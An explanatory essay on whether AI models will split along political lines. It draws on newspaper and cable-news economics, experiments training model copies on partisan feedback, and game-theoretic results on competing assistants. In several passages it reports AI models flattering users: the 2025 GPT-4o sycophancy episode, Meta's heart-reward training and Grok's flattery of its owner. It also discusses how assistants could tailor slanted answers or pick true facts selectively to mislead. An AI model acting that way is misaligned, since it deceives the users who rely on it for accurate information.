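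Forecasts provide a broader test, because everyone soon learns whether they were right. Gentzkow and Shapiro collected evidence that when American forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters have no fans to please, so Gentzkow and Shapiro also compared the New York Times sports editors' predictions for American football games from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. The editors picked the New York Giants slightly more often than the average team and the New York Jets less often, and showed no overall favouritism towards the local teams. If slant came mainly from readers' wish for good news, the editors should have favoured those teams.

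That is reassuring for answers about crime rates and election results, which users can check against public records. It is less reassuring for answers about the effects of a tax or the conduct of a foreign war, where the truth may take years to emerge, if it ever does.

### What newspapers show about audiences and owners

Slant can come from what audiences want or from what owners want. The largest test of these two explanations, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), compared the language of 433 American daily newspapers with speeches in Congress in 2005. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times that year and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The study scored newspapers as further to the right if their news pages used more of the phrases Republicans favoured.

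They then compared each newspaper's sales across postal districts, using political donations to estimate how Republican each district was. Right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in Republican districts, even within the same city, and left-leaning newspapers sold relatively worse there. From these sales they estimated the most profitable slant for each newspaper, and the actual slant was close to it on average. Moving one standard deviation away, a typical difference between newspapers, would have cost a newspaper about 18% of its variable profit, although this estimate is imprecise.

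Local politics explained about 22% of the differences in slant between newspapers in the same state. Owners explained about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the researchers accounted for location, newspapers with the same owner were barely more alike than others, and owners' political donations did not predict slant. The researchers attribute more than half of the variation in their slant scores to measurement error, so the 22% figure understates the influence of local politics.

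To account for the possibility that newspapers shaped their readers' politics rather than followed them, the researchers used local church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how an area votes but which a newspaper is unlikely to have changed. Their estimate of readers' influence on slant stayed about the same.

So newspapers do suit their audiences, as both models predict. But the study measured wording, and "death tax" and "estate tax" are names for the same tax. Two newspapers could score far apart and still report the same tax rate, threshold and number of families who pay. The results show that audiences can make newspapers' coverage differ politically, but not that they can make newspapers disagree about checkable facts.

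### Why television is less clear

Owners may play a larger role in television. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) studied the three main American cable news channels, CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They used the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number, and that cable companies assigned these numbers partly according to when a channel happened to join. For each standard deviation by which Fox News's number was lower for such reasons, people watched it about 2.5 minutes more per week. This extra viewing raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of the channel number.

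The researchers also estimated which slant would attract the most viewing. For all three channels, that slant was close to the centre, and Fox News was well to the right of it. By moving there, Fox could have gained about 5 minutes of viewing per person per week in 2000 and 35 minutes in 2008, on top of roughly 60 minutes.

Martin and Yurukoglu do not conclude that the owner gave up viewers for the sake of politics, though it looks that way. Fox earned most of its revenue from fees paid by cable companies, which may pay more for a channel unlike the others. Some audiences are also worth more to advertisers. In addition, the estimate assumes that CNN and MSNBC would have kept the same political positions. MSNBC began moving left around 2006 as a change of business strategy, after ten years with no obvious slant.

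Owners do seem to have some freedom over coverage when customers don't react much. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) examined stations bought by the three largest television conglomerates. Coverage of local events and politics changed considerably, in different directions under different owners, but audiences hardly responded.

Competition can discourage a slant that only the owner wants, because a more accurate rival can win over the customers it drives away, but a slant that customers want is part of the product. Grok's flattery of Elon Musk looks like the first kind, since few users can have wanted it.

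### What carries over to assistants

People use the same assistant for politics and for work. If Levitz is right that political bias makes an assistant worse at work, this raises χ, the dislike of slant in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. But someone who depends on an assistant for spreadsheets may also put up with political answers they dislike, just as the television audiences put up with changes in local coverage. That would give owners more room to slant an assistant than they had with newspapers, where the 2010 study found that a mismatch with readers was expensive.

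Users can check an assistant's claims much more easily than they could check a printed newspaper's. A user who doubts a crime rate can open the official table or ask another assistant within seconds. If users want the truth, this should give sellers a strong incentive to be honest about checkable facts, and the 28% threshold in the example above does not seem hard to reach.

But people rarely check an answer that sounds right, and slant moves answers towards what the user already believes, so users will probably accept a slanted answer and check a surprising honest one. A conservative user may also treat a correction from a progressive assistant as another implausible report from a poor source. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model avoids this problem because its readers know that competitors' corrections are true. Real users would have to work out whether a correction is true, so a public record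 that both sides accept is likely to be a better check than a rival assistant.

New sellers can enter the market cheaply by adjusting an existing model, as the makers of GIPPR and Truth Search AI did. Each new seller can serve a smaller and more extreme group if customers want their views confirmed, or act as another check on its rivals if customers want the truth. However, Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that extra competitors add little when they all rely on the same sources or reprint the same news agency stories. A similar limit would apply to ten assistants built on one company's model.

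Selecting facts is also easy for an assistant. In Xiang and Sarvary's model, an outlet can slant only if it pays to collect more facts than it has room to print. If 60% of the facts about a health programme are favourable, an outlet that collects only as many facts as it prints has to give that impression, but one that collects twice as many can choose a set anywhere from 20% to 100% favourable. A newspaper would have to pay reporters to find the extra facts. An assistant can search dozens of documents before writing three paragraphs, so it could support almost any impression with true statements.

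The greatest difference is that a newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, while an assistant writes a new answer for each user. Broadcasters have tailored their coverage to a small extent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, CNN displayed an American flag prominently on its domestic channel but soon dropped it from its international one. An assistant could tailor its answers much more. In the first worked example, a single assistant could report 1 to one user and 3 to another. This fragmentation would come from within-model differences, and neither user would need to switch to a partisan product.

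Tailoring also removes two of the protections in the reputation model. An assistant with equal numbers of users on each side has a reason to be honest only while it gives both sides the same answer. Once it can infer who is asking, it can gain both sides' trust by telling them different things. The second protection is exposure by rivals. Anyone could buy a competing newspaper and publish its mistakes, but an assistant's answer goes to one person. To detect slant, competitors and researchers must rely on users to share their answers, or pose as users with different politics and compare the results.

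## The view that feedback from sorted users will pull models apart

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models can drift apart without anyone choosing a slant, unlike in the economists' models, where a publisher chooses it. Suppose conservatives slightly prefer one assistant and progressives another. If each developer uses its own customers' ratings in post-training, each model moves a little towards the people who already like it. New customers then see a clearer political difference between the two and sort themselves more sharply. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

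The loop depends on three conditions. People must choose assistants partly by politics. Models must learn lasting differences from their own users' feedback, and these must extend beyond the questions those users rated. The differences must also be noticeable enough to guide people's later choices. Any of these conditions could fail, for instance if people care mostly about price and quality, or if developers balance the ratings before using them.

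Similar loops can occur in any service that learns from its customers. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups of users who drift towards whichever service predicts best for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. In one simulation, three groups with different needs started out evenly divided between two services, but a slight disturbance sent each group to a single service.

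### Training copies of a model on opposite audiences

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether language models learn their audience's politics. They used two copies of the same open model, which anyone can download and retrain. One copy received feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from an audience with those proportions reversed. The questions came from OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice Pew Research Center survey questions that shows how each party's supporters answered.

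For each of 500 training questions, the model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated users, each with a party, then preferred the answer most popular with their party's real supporters and rejected the least popular one. The researchers trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

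They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Averaged over five runs, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions. The figure was 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all fifteen runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. For any one model, all five runs would go that way by chance only about 3% of the time.

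The political shift was smaller than these percentages suggest. An answer chosen by 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans has a Democratic margin of 20 points. The paper's figures imply that the two copies' average margins differed by only about 2.4 to 4.5 points. Many answers changed but moved little toward either party, and some moved in the opposite direction from the one expected.

Lighter training also led to much less divergence. With one pass through the feedback instead of two, and a learning rate a third as high, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of questions and those of Mistral on 3.8%. A developer that gives user ratings little influence might therefore see hardly any divergence, even with a very one-sided audience.

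### Topics left out of the training

A model that learned only its audience's views on the rated topics would pose a limited problem. To test whether the learning extended to other topics, Törnberg and colleagues removed all the questions on one broad subject, such as economic policy, trained the copies on the rest, and tested them on the missing subject, doing this for four subjects in all.

The copies of Qwen still differed on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% when the researchers worded the instructions differently. They kept between two-thirds and somewhat more than four-fifths of the political gap that appeared when training covered every subject. Mistral's political shift carried over reliably only to economics and welfare, while GPT-OSS's answers changed without a consistent political direction. Some tests were very small. Foreign policy had only eight usable questions, so one changed answer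 moved the result by 12.5 percentage points.

One possible explanation is that feedback on taxes shifts internal activity tied to partisan language, which could also shift answers on immigration. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used text from Congress to find a pattern of activity in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, that separates Republican from Democratic language. Given one text from each party, the pattern ranked them correctly 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing it while the model was writing systematically changed the output.

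But Tam studied a different model, and nobody has shown that Törnberg and colleagues' training worked this way. Their uneven results suggest that each model links political issues in its own way, rather than shifting along a single left-right scale.

### More feedback, and shared feedback

In another experiment, the researchers varied the amount of feedback while keeping the questions and the audience's political make-up the same. They used an even smaller version of Qwen, with one run per setting. The copies differed on 20.6% of test questions with 10 simulated users per question, 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50, so the models moved further apart without the audience becoming more extreme.

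They then replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The copies differed on 31.9% of questions with no shared feedback, 21.3% with a quarter shared, 16.9% with half, and 10.0% with three-quarters. When all the feedback came from the same population, the copies differed on 3.8%.

The main experiment had no baseline pair trained on the same mix of feedback, so some of the 40.9% disagreement between the copies of Qwen may be random variation from training. The fully pooled pair comes close to such a baseline because its two copies received separate random samples from one population. The 3.8% disagreement between them suggests that chance accounts for only a small part of the divergence, at least in this one run of one small model.

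*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) gives a little more reason to doubt that random variation explains the differences. It found that further training can shift a model's score on political quizzes, but its experiments suggested that copies retrained on the same data were functionally equivalent. Törnberg and colleagues rely mainly on the direction of the differences, because random variation could make two copies disagree but would not consistently make the copy with the Democratic audience more Democratic.

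### When the differences grow

The training experiments cover one round of learning. To see what many rounds would do, Törnberg and colleagues built a simulation of 5,000 users and four models on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around +0.4, while the models start near the middle with small random differences. In each round, users tend to choose the model closest to their own politics. A number called α (alpha) sets how much this closeness matters to them. Each model then moves according to this rule:

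z(t+1) = z(t) + η(f − z(t)) − λz(t)

Here z is the model's position and f is the average feedback from its current users. η (eta) sets how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the developer pulls the model back towards the middle (regularisation).

Take a model whose users are 90% Republican. Its average feedback is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. If that audience never changes, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, the model moves from 0 to 0.016 in the first round and to about 0.031 in the second. It settles where the two pulls balance:

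z = ηf / (η + λ) = (0.05 × 0.32) / 0.06 ≈ 0.27

If λ is 0.05 instead, the model settles at 0.16. With a fixed audience it never becomes as partisan as its average user.

In the full simulation the audience changes too, so whether the models separate depends on how sharply users sort. A model moves outwards only if its audience's distance from the middle, f, is more than (1 + λ/η) times its own distance, z. With the first set of values, that factor is 1.2.

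The simulation's estimates come from an earlier experiment on how people choose assistants, which found a gap of up to 19.9 percentage points between the parties' choices. With two rivals, that gap implies audiences split about 60/40, with average feedback of 0.08 on either side. This is enough to separate rivals that are 0.05 from the middle, where moving outwards takes feedback above 0.06. Rivals that are 0.10 from the middle move back together, because moving outwards from there takes more than 0.12.

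The experiment did not measure how far apart people thought the models were, so its results are compatible with either outcome. The main simulation sets α at 4, which roughly matches the outcome where the models separate. The other outcome corresponds to an α of about 2.

A more general rule follows from the same equations. Users are about 0.41 from the middle on average, so a model slightly to one side, at z, attracts an audience that averages about 0.41αz. Small differences between models therefore grow when

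0.41α > 1 + λ/η

and shrink when the left side is smaller. With η at 0.05 and λ at 0.01, α must exceed about 2.9. If λ rises to 0.05, the threshold becomes about 4.9, so stronger regularisation stops the growth in the main simulation. Weaker learning has a similar effect. The gentler training regime corresponds to an η of about 0.018, which puts the threshold at about 3.8 even with the smaller λ.

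Where the models separated, small early differences determined which way they went. Their starting and final positions had a correlation of 0.974, so a model that began slightly to the left almost always stayed there relative to the others. When the researchers let users choose as usual but randomly reassigned their feedback among the models, the separation largely disappeared. When users tended to return to the same assistant, the models separated more.

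These results show that the loop can sustain itself, but not how soon it would, because a round does not correspond to a month or a product release. The simulated users also choose assistants only by political fit and habit. A real conservative might choose a progressive-leaning assistant because it writes better code, and would then send its developer some conservative feedback.

### Opinions and checkable facts

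All these experiments used survey questions about attitudes, which have no correct answer. The 12% to 41% figures therefore measure divergence in opinions, and we can't use them to estimate how often partisan assistants would disagree about a checkable fact.

In Dean and colleagues' theory, services specialise because different models serve different groups best. If the same model is best for every group, all the services converge on it, and users have no reason to prefer one over another. So if Democrats and Republicans both reward assistants for giving the correct crime rate, their feedback should pull both assistants towards it, however thoroughly the users have sorted themselves.

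Users may instead reward the figure they expected to hear, like the newspaper readers who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Each assistant would then learn its own side's mistakes. The simulated users in the training experiment behaved this way, since they always preferred their party's most popular answer. If a question had asked whether crime had risen, and the parties had held different beliefs about it, the procedure would have trained the two copies to disagree about a fact.

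An assistant could also become less accurate on subjects its users seldom raise. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) analyses markets in which some users stick with a favourite service and others pick whichever performs best for them. It proves that when at least half of choices are made out of loyalty, a service can come to serve its own users perfectly, with no limit on how badly it would serve everyone else. This can happen even when a single model would have served everyone well, because the service gets no data from the people it would serve badly.

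The proof covers simple linear models, although a small neural network showed the same pattern in an experiment. Commercial assistants have a large advantage over these models because their pretraining covers subjects their users never mention. A conservative assistant whose customers never ask about vaccines would start out knowing their safety record, and would lose that knowledge only if training on other subjects damaged it.

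### What developers train on

Companies do train assistants on their own users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the use of these ratings and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

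In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict which of the company's assistant's replies would get a heart emoji from users, then used its predictions to train new versions of the assistant. In live tests, the version trained most strongly to get hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that goal. Its tone also became more bubbly, and too much of this training could produce sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

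Neither case shows political drift. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of Meta's messages, often when they were bonding with the assistant or asking for recommendations or help with personal writing. Even in the strongest version, hearts had a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and Meta used expert annotators to judge the last two. OpenAI also combines user ratings with checks on whether answers are correct and safe. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI starts with written principles for the model's behaviour and uses ratings to help teach the model to apply them. The signals other than user feedback may work like the simulation's λ, limiting how far a model moves toward its audience's views.

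The 90/10 audiences are also far from today's market. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey in which 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 8% Grok. The figures for all the listed chatbots add up to more than 100%, so some people must use more than one. A product with as many users as ChatGPT is unlikely to have an audience that is 90% from one party. A small partisan assistant could more easily attract such an audience, but it would have fewer ratings to learn from.

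Törnberg and colleagues accept most of these limits. They chose a strong contrast to make the mechanism visible, and do not present their results as an estimate of what is happening in commercial products. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether users would notice the differences between the two copies and sort themselves accordingly. They suggest an experiment in which people choose between the copies without knowing which is which.

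AI products show little sign of the spiral so far. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 AI-written texts on Swedish political issues. Five of the six models usually stayed near the middle, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. Brookings also found that Grok was the only chatbot it tested whose politics had changed noticeably as power shifted in Washington. But Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views, which is a simpler explanation for the exception than user feedback.

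Small changes would be harder to trace. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots in the weeks before the November midterm elections. Their judgements drifted from day to day, but after 25 days several models' answers about presidential actions were still closer to their own earlier answers than to other models' answers. The drift could have come from model updates or from news the chatbots found through web search. To test for the spiral, researchers would need to know which users' ratings went into each update, and developers disclose little about that.

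### Who would define the shared target

If the spiral appears, the pooling test suggests that a company running several assistants could counter it by combining their users' ratings before training any of them, or by giving each party's users equal weight. Törnberg and colleagues also recommend stronger regularisation and testing how an update would turn out with a different audience.

Pooling feedback is harder when rival companies serve the two sides, because each has reason to protect its data and please its existing customers. Törnberg and colleagues propose shared reference datasets, independent audits and public systems for collecting feedback, perhaps with government help, so that companies would not have to exchange raw user data.

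As an alternative that needs less cooperation, Narang and colleagues propose training a model partly on its rivals' answers. In their simulation of services that predict whether people have jobs, this raised one service's accuracy across the whole population from about 60% to 78%. In another test, about 50 borrowed answers produced most of the gain. Some developers have already trained language models on other companies' outputs, so this may be happening without any plan to keep models from diverging. The method works if most rivals serve the whole population well, or if the company can identify one that does. If every rival has specialised, the company needs to know which of them to trust on which questions. In each case, the model also copies its rivals' mistakes.

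Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling feedback still requires political choices, including which groups to represent, how to combine conflicting views and when to protect a minority from the majority. They do not want market share or engineering convenience to determine these choices, and call for open procedures, independent oversight and ways for the public to challenge the result.

A single target may not be desirable for questions of value. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that offering models with different political views could lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also worried that people would choose models that only told them what they already believed.

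There is less room for this dispute over checkable facts, because a developer can train an assistant to match the public record instead of anyone's preferences. Pooling ratings from both parties' users would not by itself make the assistants accurate. If most users in both parties believe that crime rose when it fell, their combined ratings will reward the wrong answer, and the assistants will agree on it.

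## The view that rival biases can leave the user well informed

Agreement between assistants doesn't guarantee that they are right, and a user can still reach the truth with help from assistants that disagree. Courts rely on disagreement between a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Each wants a particular verdict and neither tries to be balanced, but a judge who hears both may learn more than either would have revealed alone. Economists have worked out when this happens, and computer scientists have recently extended those results to competing AI assistants.

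### Parties who can withhold evidence but not invent it

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assumed that evidence is verifiable, so a party can leave out a fact but can't make one up. A decision maker who knows what evidence exists and what each party wants may not need competition, because she can assume that whatever a party leaves out hurts its case. Suppose an assistant wants a voter to believe that crime is falling, and gives her the murder rate for every year except last year. If she knows that the government publishes the figure annually, she will guess that last year's was high.

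A less sceptical voter will not notice that a figure is missing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect her, but that she needs less knowledge and scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival assistant arguing that crime is rising will supply the figure. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the condition in *Competition in Persuasion*: the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known.

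In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the parties also choose what to investigate. Each commits to an investigation before knowing the result, pays nothing for it, and cannot falsify what it finds. The decision maker draws the correct conclusion from everything she sees. A party can therefore add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it.

In their example, a judge starts out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that belief reaches 50%. If only the prosecutor could investigate, he would choose an investigation that pointed to guilt for 60 of every 100 defendants, made up of all 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge would convict all 60, since half of them would be guilty. If only the defence lawyer could investigate, he would choose not to, and the judge would acquit everybody. When both lawyers can investigate, there is only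 one equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither gains by changing course alone, and in it the judge always learns the truth.

Lawyers who share an interest in secrecy reveal less. In another version, the judge has to decide whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession legally or through torture, and both lawyers want to keep the answer from terrorist groups. At one moderate level of concern, they may stop revealing information once the judge is 75% sure either way, and if the concern is strong enough, neither reveals anything.

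Competition can even reduce information when each party can investigate only itself. In a 2016 revision of the paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two firms whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug's chance of working well exceeds 50%. If both firms let patients find out whether their drugs will work well for them, each sells to 34% of patients, compared with 25% if both stay silent. But a firm that does so alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent. If each firm could also test the other's drug, patients could learn the truth about both.

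AI assistants are usually closer to that last case, because any of them can cite a public record that embarrasses either party. An assistant that searches only friendly outlets, as Truth Search AI did, is less able to correct its rivals. Assistants can also state a false figure or bury an important fact in a long answer, both of which these models rule out.

### Goals that cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations instead of single reports. A user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she does not know. Several providers offer assistants that have more information than she does, and each provider wants to influence her choice. Before she arrives, the providers decide how their assistants will respond, much as a company trains a model before releasing it.

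No provider has to share the user's goal. Instead, some weighted sum of the providers' goals, plus a constant, must approximate it:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's payoff and U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' payoffs, all of which depend on her action and the facts. The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is the constant. ε (epsilon) is the largest gap that remains across all actions and sets of facts.

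In one of the paper's examples, a doctor uses AI assistants from rival drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. A prescription for one company's drug is a lost sale for the others, so if all the companies take part, the average of their goals matches the doctor's.

The same can happen in politics. Suppose two assistants both value a voter's good decision, u, but one gains an extra b if she backs a policy and the other gains b if she opposes it. Exactly one of them gains b whatever she does, so their average payoff is u + b/2, and the biases cancel with c = −b/2 and ε = 0. Biases of different sizes can also cancel. If one assistant gains 3 when she backs the policy and the other gains 1 when she opposes it, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 make the weighted average of these gains 0.75 in either case.

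If she can also abstain, the biases no longer cancel completely. Neither assistant gets a bonus if she stays home, so both have an incentive to get her to vote, and the smallest possible ε is b/4.

If both assistants gain b from her support, every set of weights gives u + b when she backs the policy and u when she doesn't, so no non-negative weights can remove the bias. A ballot measure to restrict data centres might be an example, since AI companies that otherwise disagree could all want it to fail.

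### Why opposed goals produce honest answers

Adding numbers to the example shows how the cancellation helps the voter. Suppose the policy has a 40% chance of working and the bonus b is 2. The voter earns 1 for a correct decision (backing a policy that works or opposing one that doesn't) and 0 for a wrong one. She chooses the assistant that leads her to the right decision more often.

With no information, she opposes the policy and is right 60% of the time. The assistant that favours the policy could report that the policy works whenever it does, and also in two-thirds of the cases where it doesn't. After a favourable report, the policy has a 50% chance of working, and we can assume she then backs it. She now supports the policy 80% of the time but is still right only 60% of the time.

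| What the voter hears | How often she is right | Payoff of the assistant in favour | Payoff of the assistant against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| The slanted report | 60% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| The truth | 100% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

The two assistants' payoffs always add up to 2 plus twice the share of the user's decisions that are right, so they total 4 only if she is always right. If she sometimes errs, at least one assistant has a lower payoff than it would if she knew the truth. That assistant's provider can make it honest, and she will switch to it. For example, the provider of the assistant against the policy would respond to the slanted report by making its assistant honest, raising the assistant's payoff from 1.0 to 2.2. In equilibrium, then, she always decides correctly.

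If both assistants gain from the user's support, each earns 2.2 from the slanted report and 1.8 from the truth, so neither has a reason to become honest. The user does no better than if she had ignored both.

If the bonus b were less than 1, each assistant would gain more from a correct decision than from her vote, so even a single assistant would tell her the truth.

These assistants aim to influence what the voter does, not whether she chooses them. But a real company also earns money from subscriptions or advertising, so the motives in the newspaper models apply to it too.

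### What the user has to do

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems, which have different requirements for the user. In two of them, her payoff in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a single assistant with exactly her goals could have given her.

One of these theorems applies to a user who consults every assistant before each decision. It requires that she know how each one tends to respond, question them all in the best possible way and combine their answers correctly. It also requires that a perfectly aligned assistant could have led her to the best decision given everything she and the assistants know.

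The other theorem covers a user who evaluates all the assistants, picks the one that would serve her best on average, and uses only that one, as in the voter example. A company might do this before signing a contract with a single supplier. The theorem needs no extra assumption about how much an aligned assistant could teach her, but she has to compare the products accurately. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, had already found that competition can make senders fully informative when the receiver listens to only one. Their result assumed that each sender had some chance of sharing the receiver's goals exactly.

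The remaining theorem requires less calculation from the user. In each round of conversation, she honestly reports how good each option looks to her. At the end she chooses partly at random, with better-looking options more likely. Her information and the assistants' must largely overlap, so that learning one makes the other less valuable. Her payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε, plus losses from her random choices and from estimation errors that shrink as the conversation gets longer. This bound is very loose, though. Even with two options, it guarantees nothing until the conversation has lasted more than ten quadrillion rounds. Real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem does not show that they do.

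The providers also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give another courtroom example, in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty and the judge's goal is exactly the sum of the two lawyers' goals. If each lawyer acts as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer presents a mixture of true and misleading evidence. After hearing both, the judge is right only two-thirds of the time, the same as if she had convicted everyone. Partisan providers could make the same mistake if they tuned their assistants for their own customers and ignored what the other side's assistant told people.

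### Tests on ethics, films and opinions

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect models comes closer to a person's values than any single model. In the ethics test, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and used these ratings to represent the user's values. They reworded the instructions in 100 ways and collected new ratings with each version. The best weighted mixture of these new ratings had about 52% less squared error than the best single version.

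For films, the target was the average rating from real viewers. The best mixture reduced the error by about 75%, but a simple average did worse than the best single version, so averaging models does not automatically remove their biases. The weights matter, but the theorems require only that suitable weights exist, not that the user knows them.

The researchers also tried models with more distinct outlooks, including a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, and found similar results. They then compared nine language models' answers with those of individual Americans in OpinionQA, the Pew survey data that Törnberg and colleagues also used. Across four groups of questions, the best mixture consistently matched people's answers more closely than the best single model did.

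These results make the cancellation condition more plausible but do not show that political assistants meet it. The theorems limit the gap for every action and every set of facts, while the tests measured average error. A mixture could match a voter closely on most subjects and still be far off on immigration. The tests also compared ratings and opinions, whereas a partisan seller may aim to win her vote, whatever opinions its assistant states.

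A further experiment simulated the competition using tables of payoffs instead of real conversations. Up to six providers began with the reports that suited them best, and the user chose among them. The providers she had not chosen then took turns revising their reports whenever a revision would win her over and benefit them. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for her. Even in that equilibrium, her payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum, though it sometimes equalled it. Adding a second provider usually improved her payoff significantly, which is encouraging for a market with only a few large sellers.

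### Many voters at once

The problem is harder with many users than with one, because voters want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the model to many users and find that it matters whether providers can treat users differently from one another.

If each provider can tailor its assistant to each user, every user can do about as well as with an aligned assistant that knew only what all the providers know. This requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and those parts must cancel for each user as they did for the single voter. The payoff can be separated by user if the provider wants as many votes as possible for its side, but not if it cares only about who wins, because the value of one vote then depends on all the others.

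If each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, the guarantee can fail. A fact that would lead one group to vote as the provider wishes may lead another group to vote the other way, so the provider may withhold it from both. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which this leaves all users with essentially no useful information.

The newspaper models reached the opposite conclusion, that a seller could win the trust of both sides by telling them different things. The conclusions differ because Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers have to guess which newspapers are good, while Collina and colleagues' users know how every assistant would treat them and choose the most useful one. A provider that tailors its answers to mislead a user therefore loses her to a rival.

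### Good decisions without shared facts

The theorems guarantee good decisions, but they don't guarantee that the assistants will say the same things. In the version where the user picks one assistant, the others can say anything. A conservative and a progressive could choose different assistants, hear different facts and both vote in line with their own goals. Fragmentation would be real but less harmful than it seems.

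Even a user who decides correctly may not learn all the facts. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that directly opposed parties reveal everything under a technical condition. Collina and colleagues point out that the condition can hold only if every possible state of the world calls for a different action. A voter who can only say yes or no has far fewer actions than there are possible crime rates. If she should oppose a policy whether the murder rate is 5 or 6 per 100,000, neither assistant has to tell her which figure is correct.

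The canceling also applies only to the providers' goals, not to their figures. If one assistant reports a murder rate of 4 and the other 8, the theorems don't imply that the true rate is 6. Someone who wants the rate itself, perhaps for a school essay, needs an accurate source. The guarantee helps her only if getting the number right is the decision she cares about.

The user in these models wants to decide well and, unlike Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspaper readers, gets no pleasure from hearing that she was right all along. If her payoff included that pleasure, an assistant perfectly aligned with her would flatter her to some extent, and competition would push providers towards doing the same.

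This view also depends on the user and the providers starting with the same beliefs about how likely each possibility is, which is rarely true of political opponents. A voter who is nearly certain that official crime statistics are fake may dismiss an honest assistant as the worst on the market.

Even an open-minded user has to compare several assistants, which takes more effort than reading two newspapers because an assistant's answers depend on what she asks. She can look up a crime rate but seldom finds out whether a vote was right, so she has little evidence for judging which assistant gives the best political advice. The theorems assume that providers cannot change their assistants after she has evaluated them, but a provider can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, so her verdict may quickly go out of date.

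## Do today's assistants agree on checkable facts?

Two tests published in May 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news, and the best four answered more than 90% correctly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) asked five AI systems to judge 1,000 claims, and they failed to agree on 672.

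Two assistants that both answer a question correctly must agree on it, so two highly accurate assistants must agree on most questions. In the news test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% of the questions right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. They therefore gave the same answer to at least 90.6% of the questions, even if they never missed the same one.

Jordanov's result looks worse partly because five systems have more chances to disagree than two. On average, any two of his systems chose the same verdict on 60% of claims, but all five agreed on only 33%. The remaining gap, between 60% and 90%, comes from the questions and the answer options.

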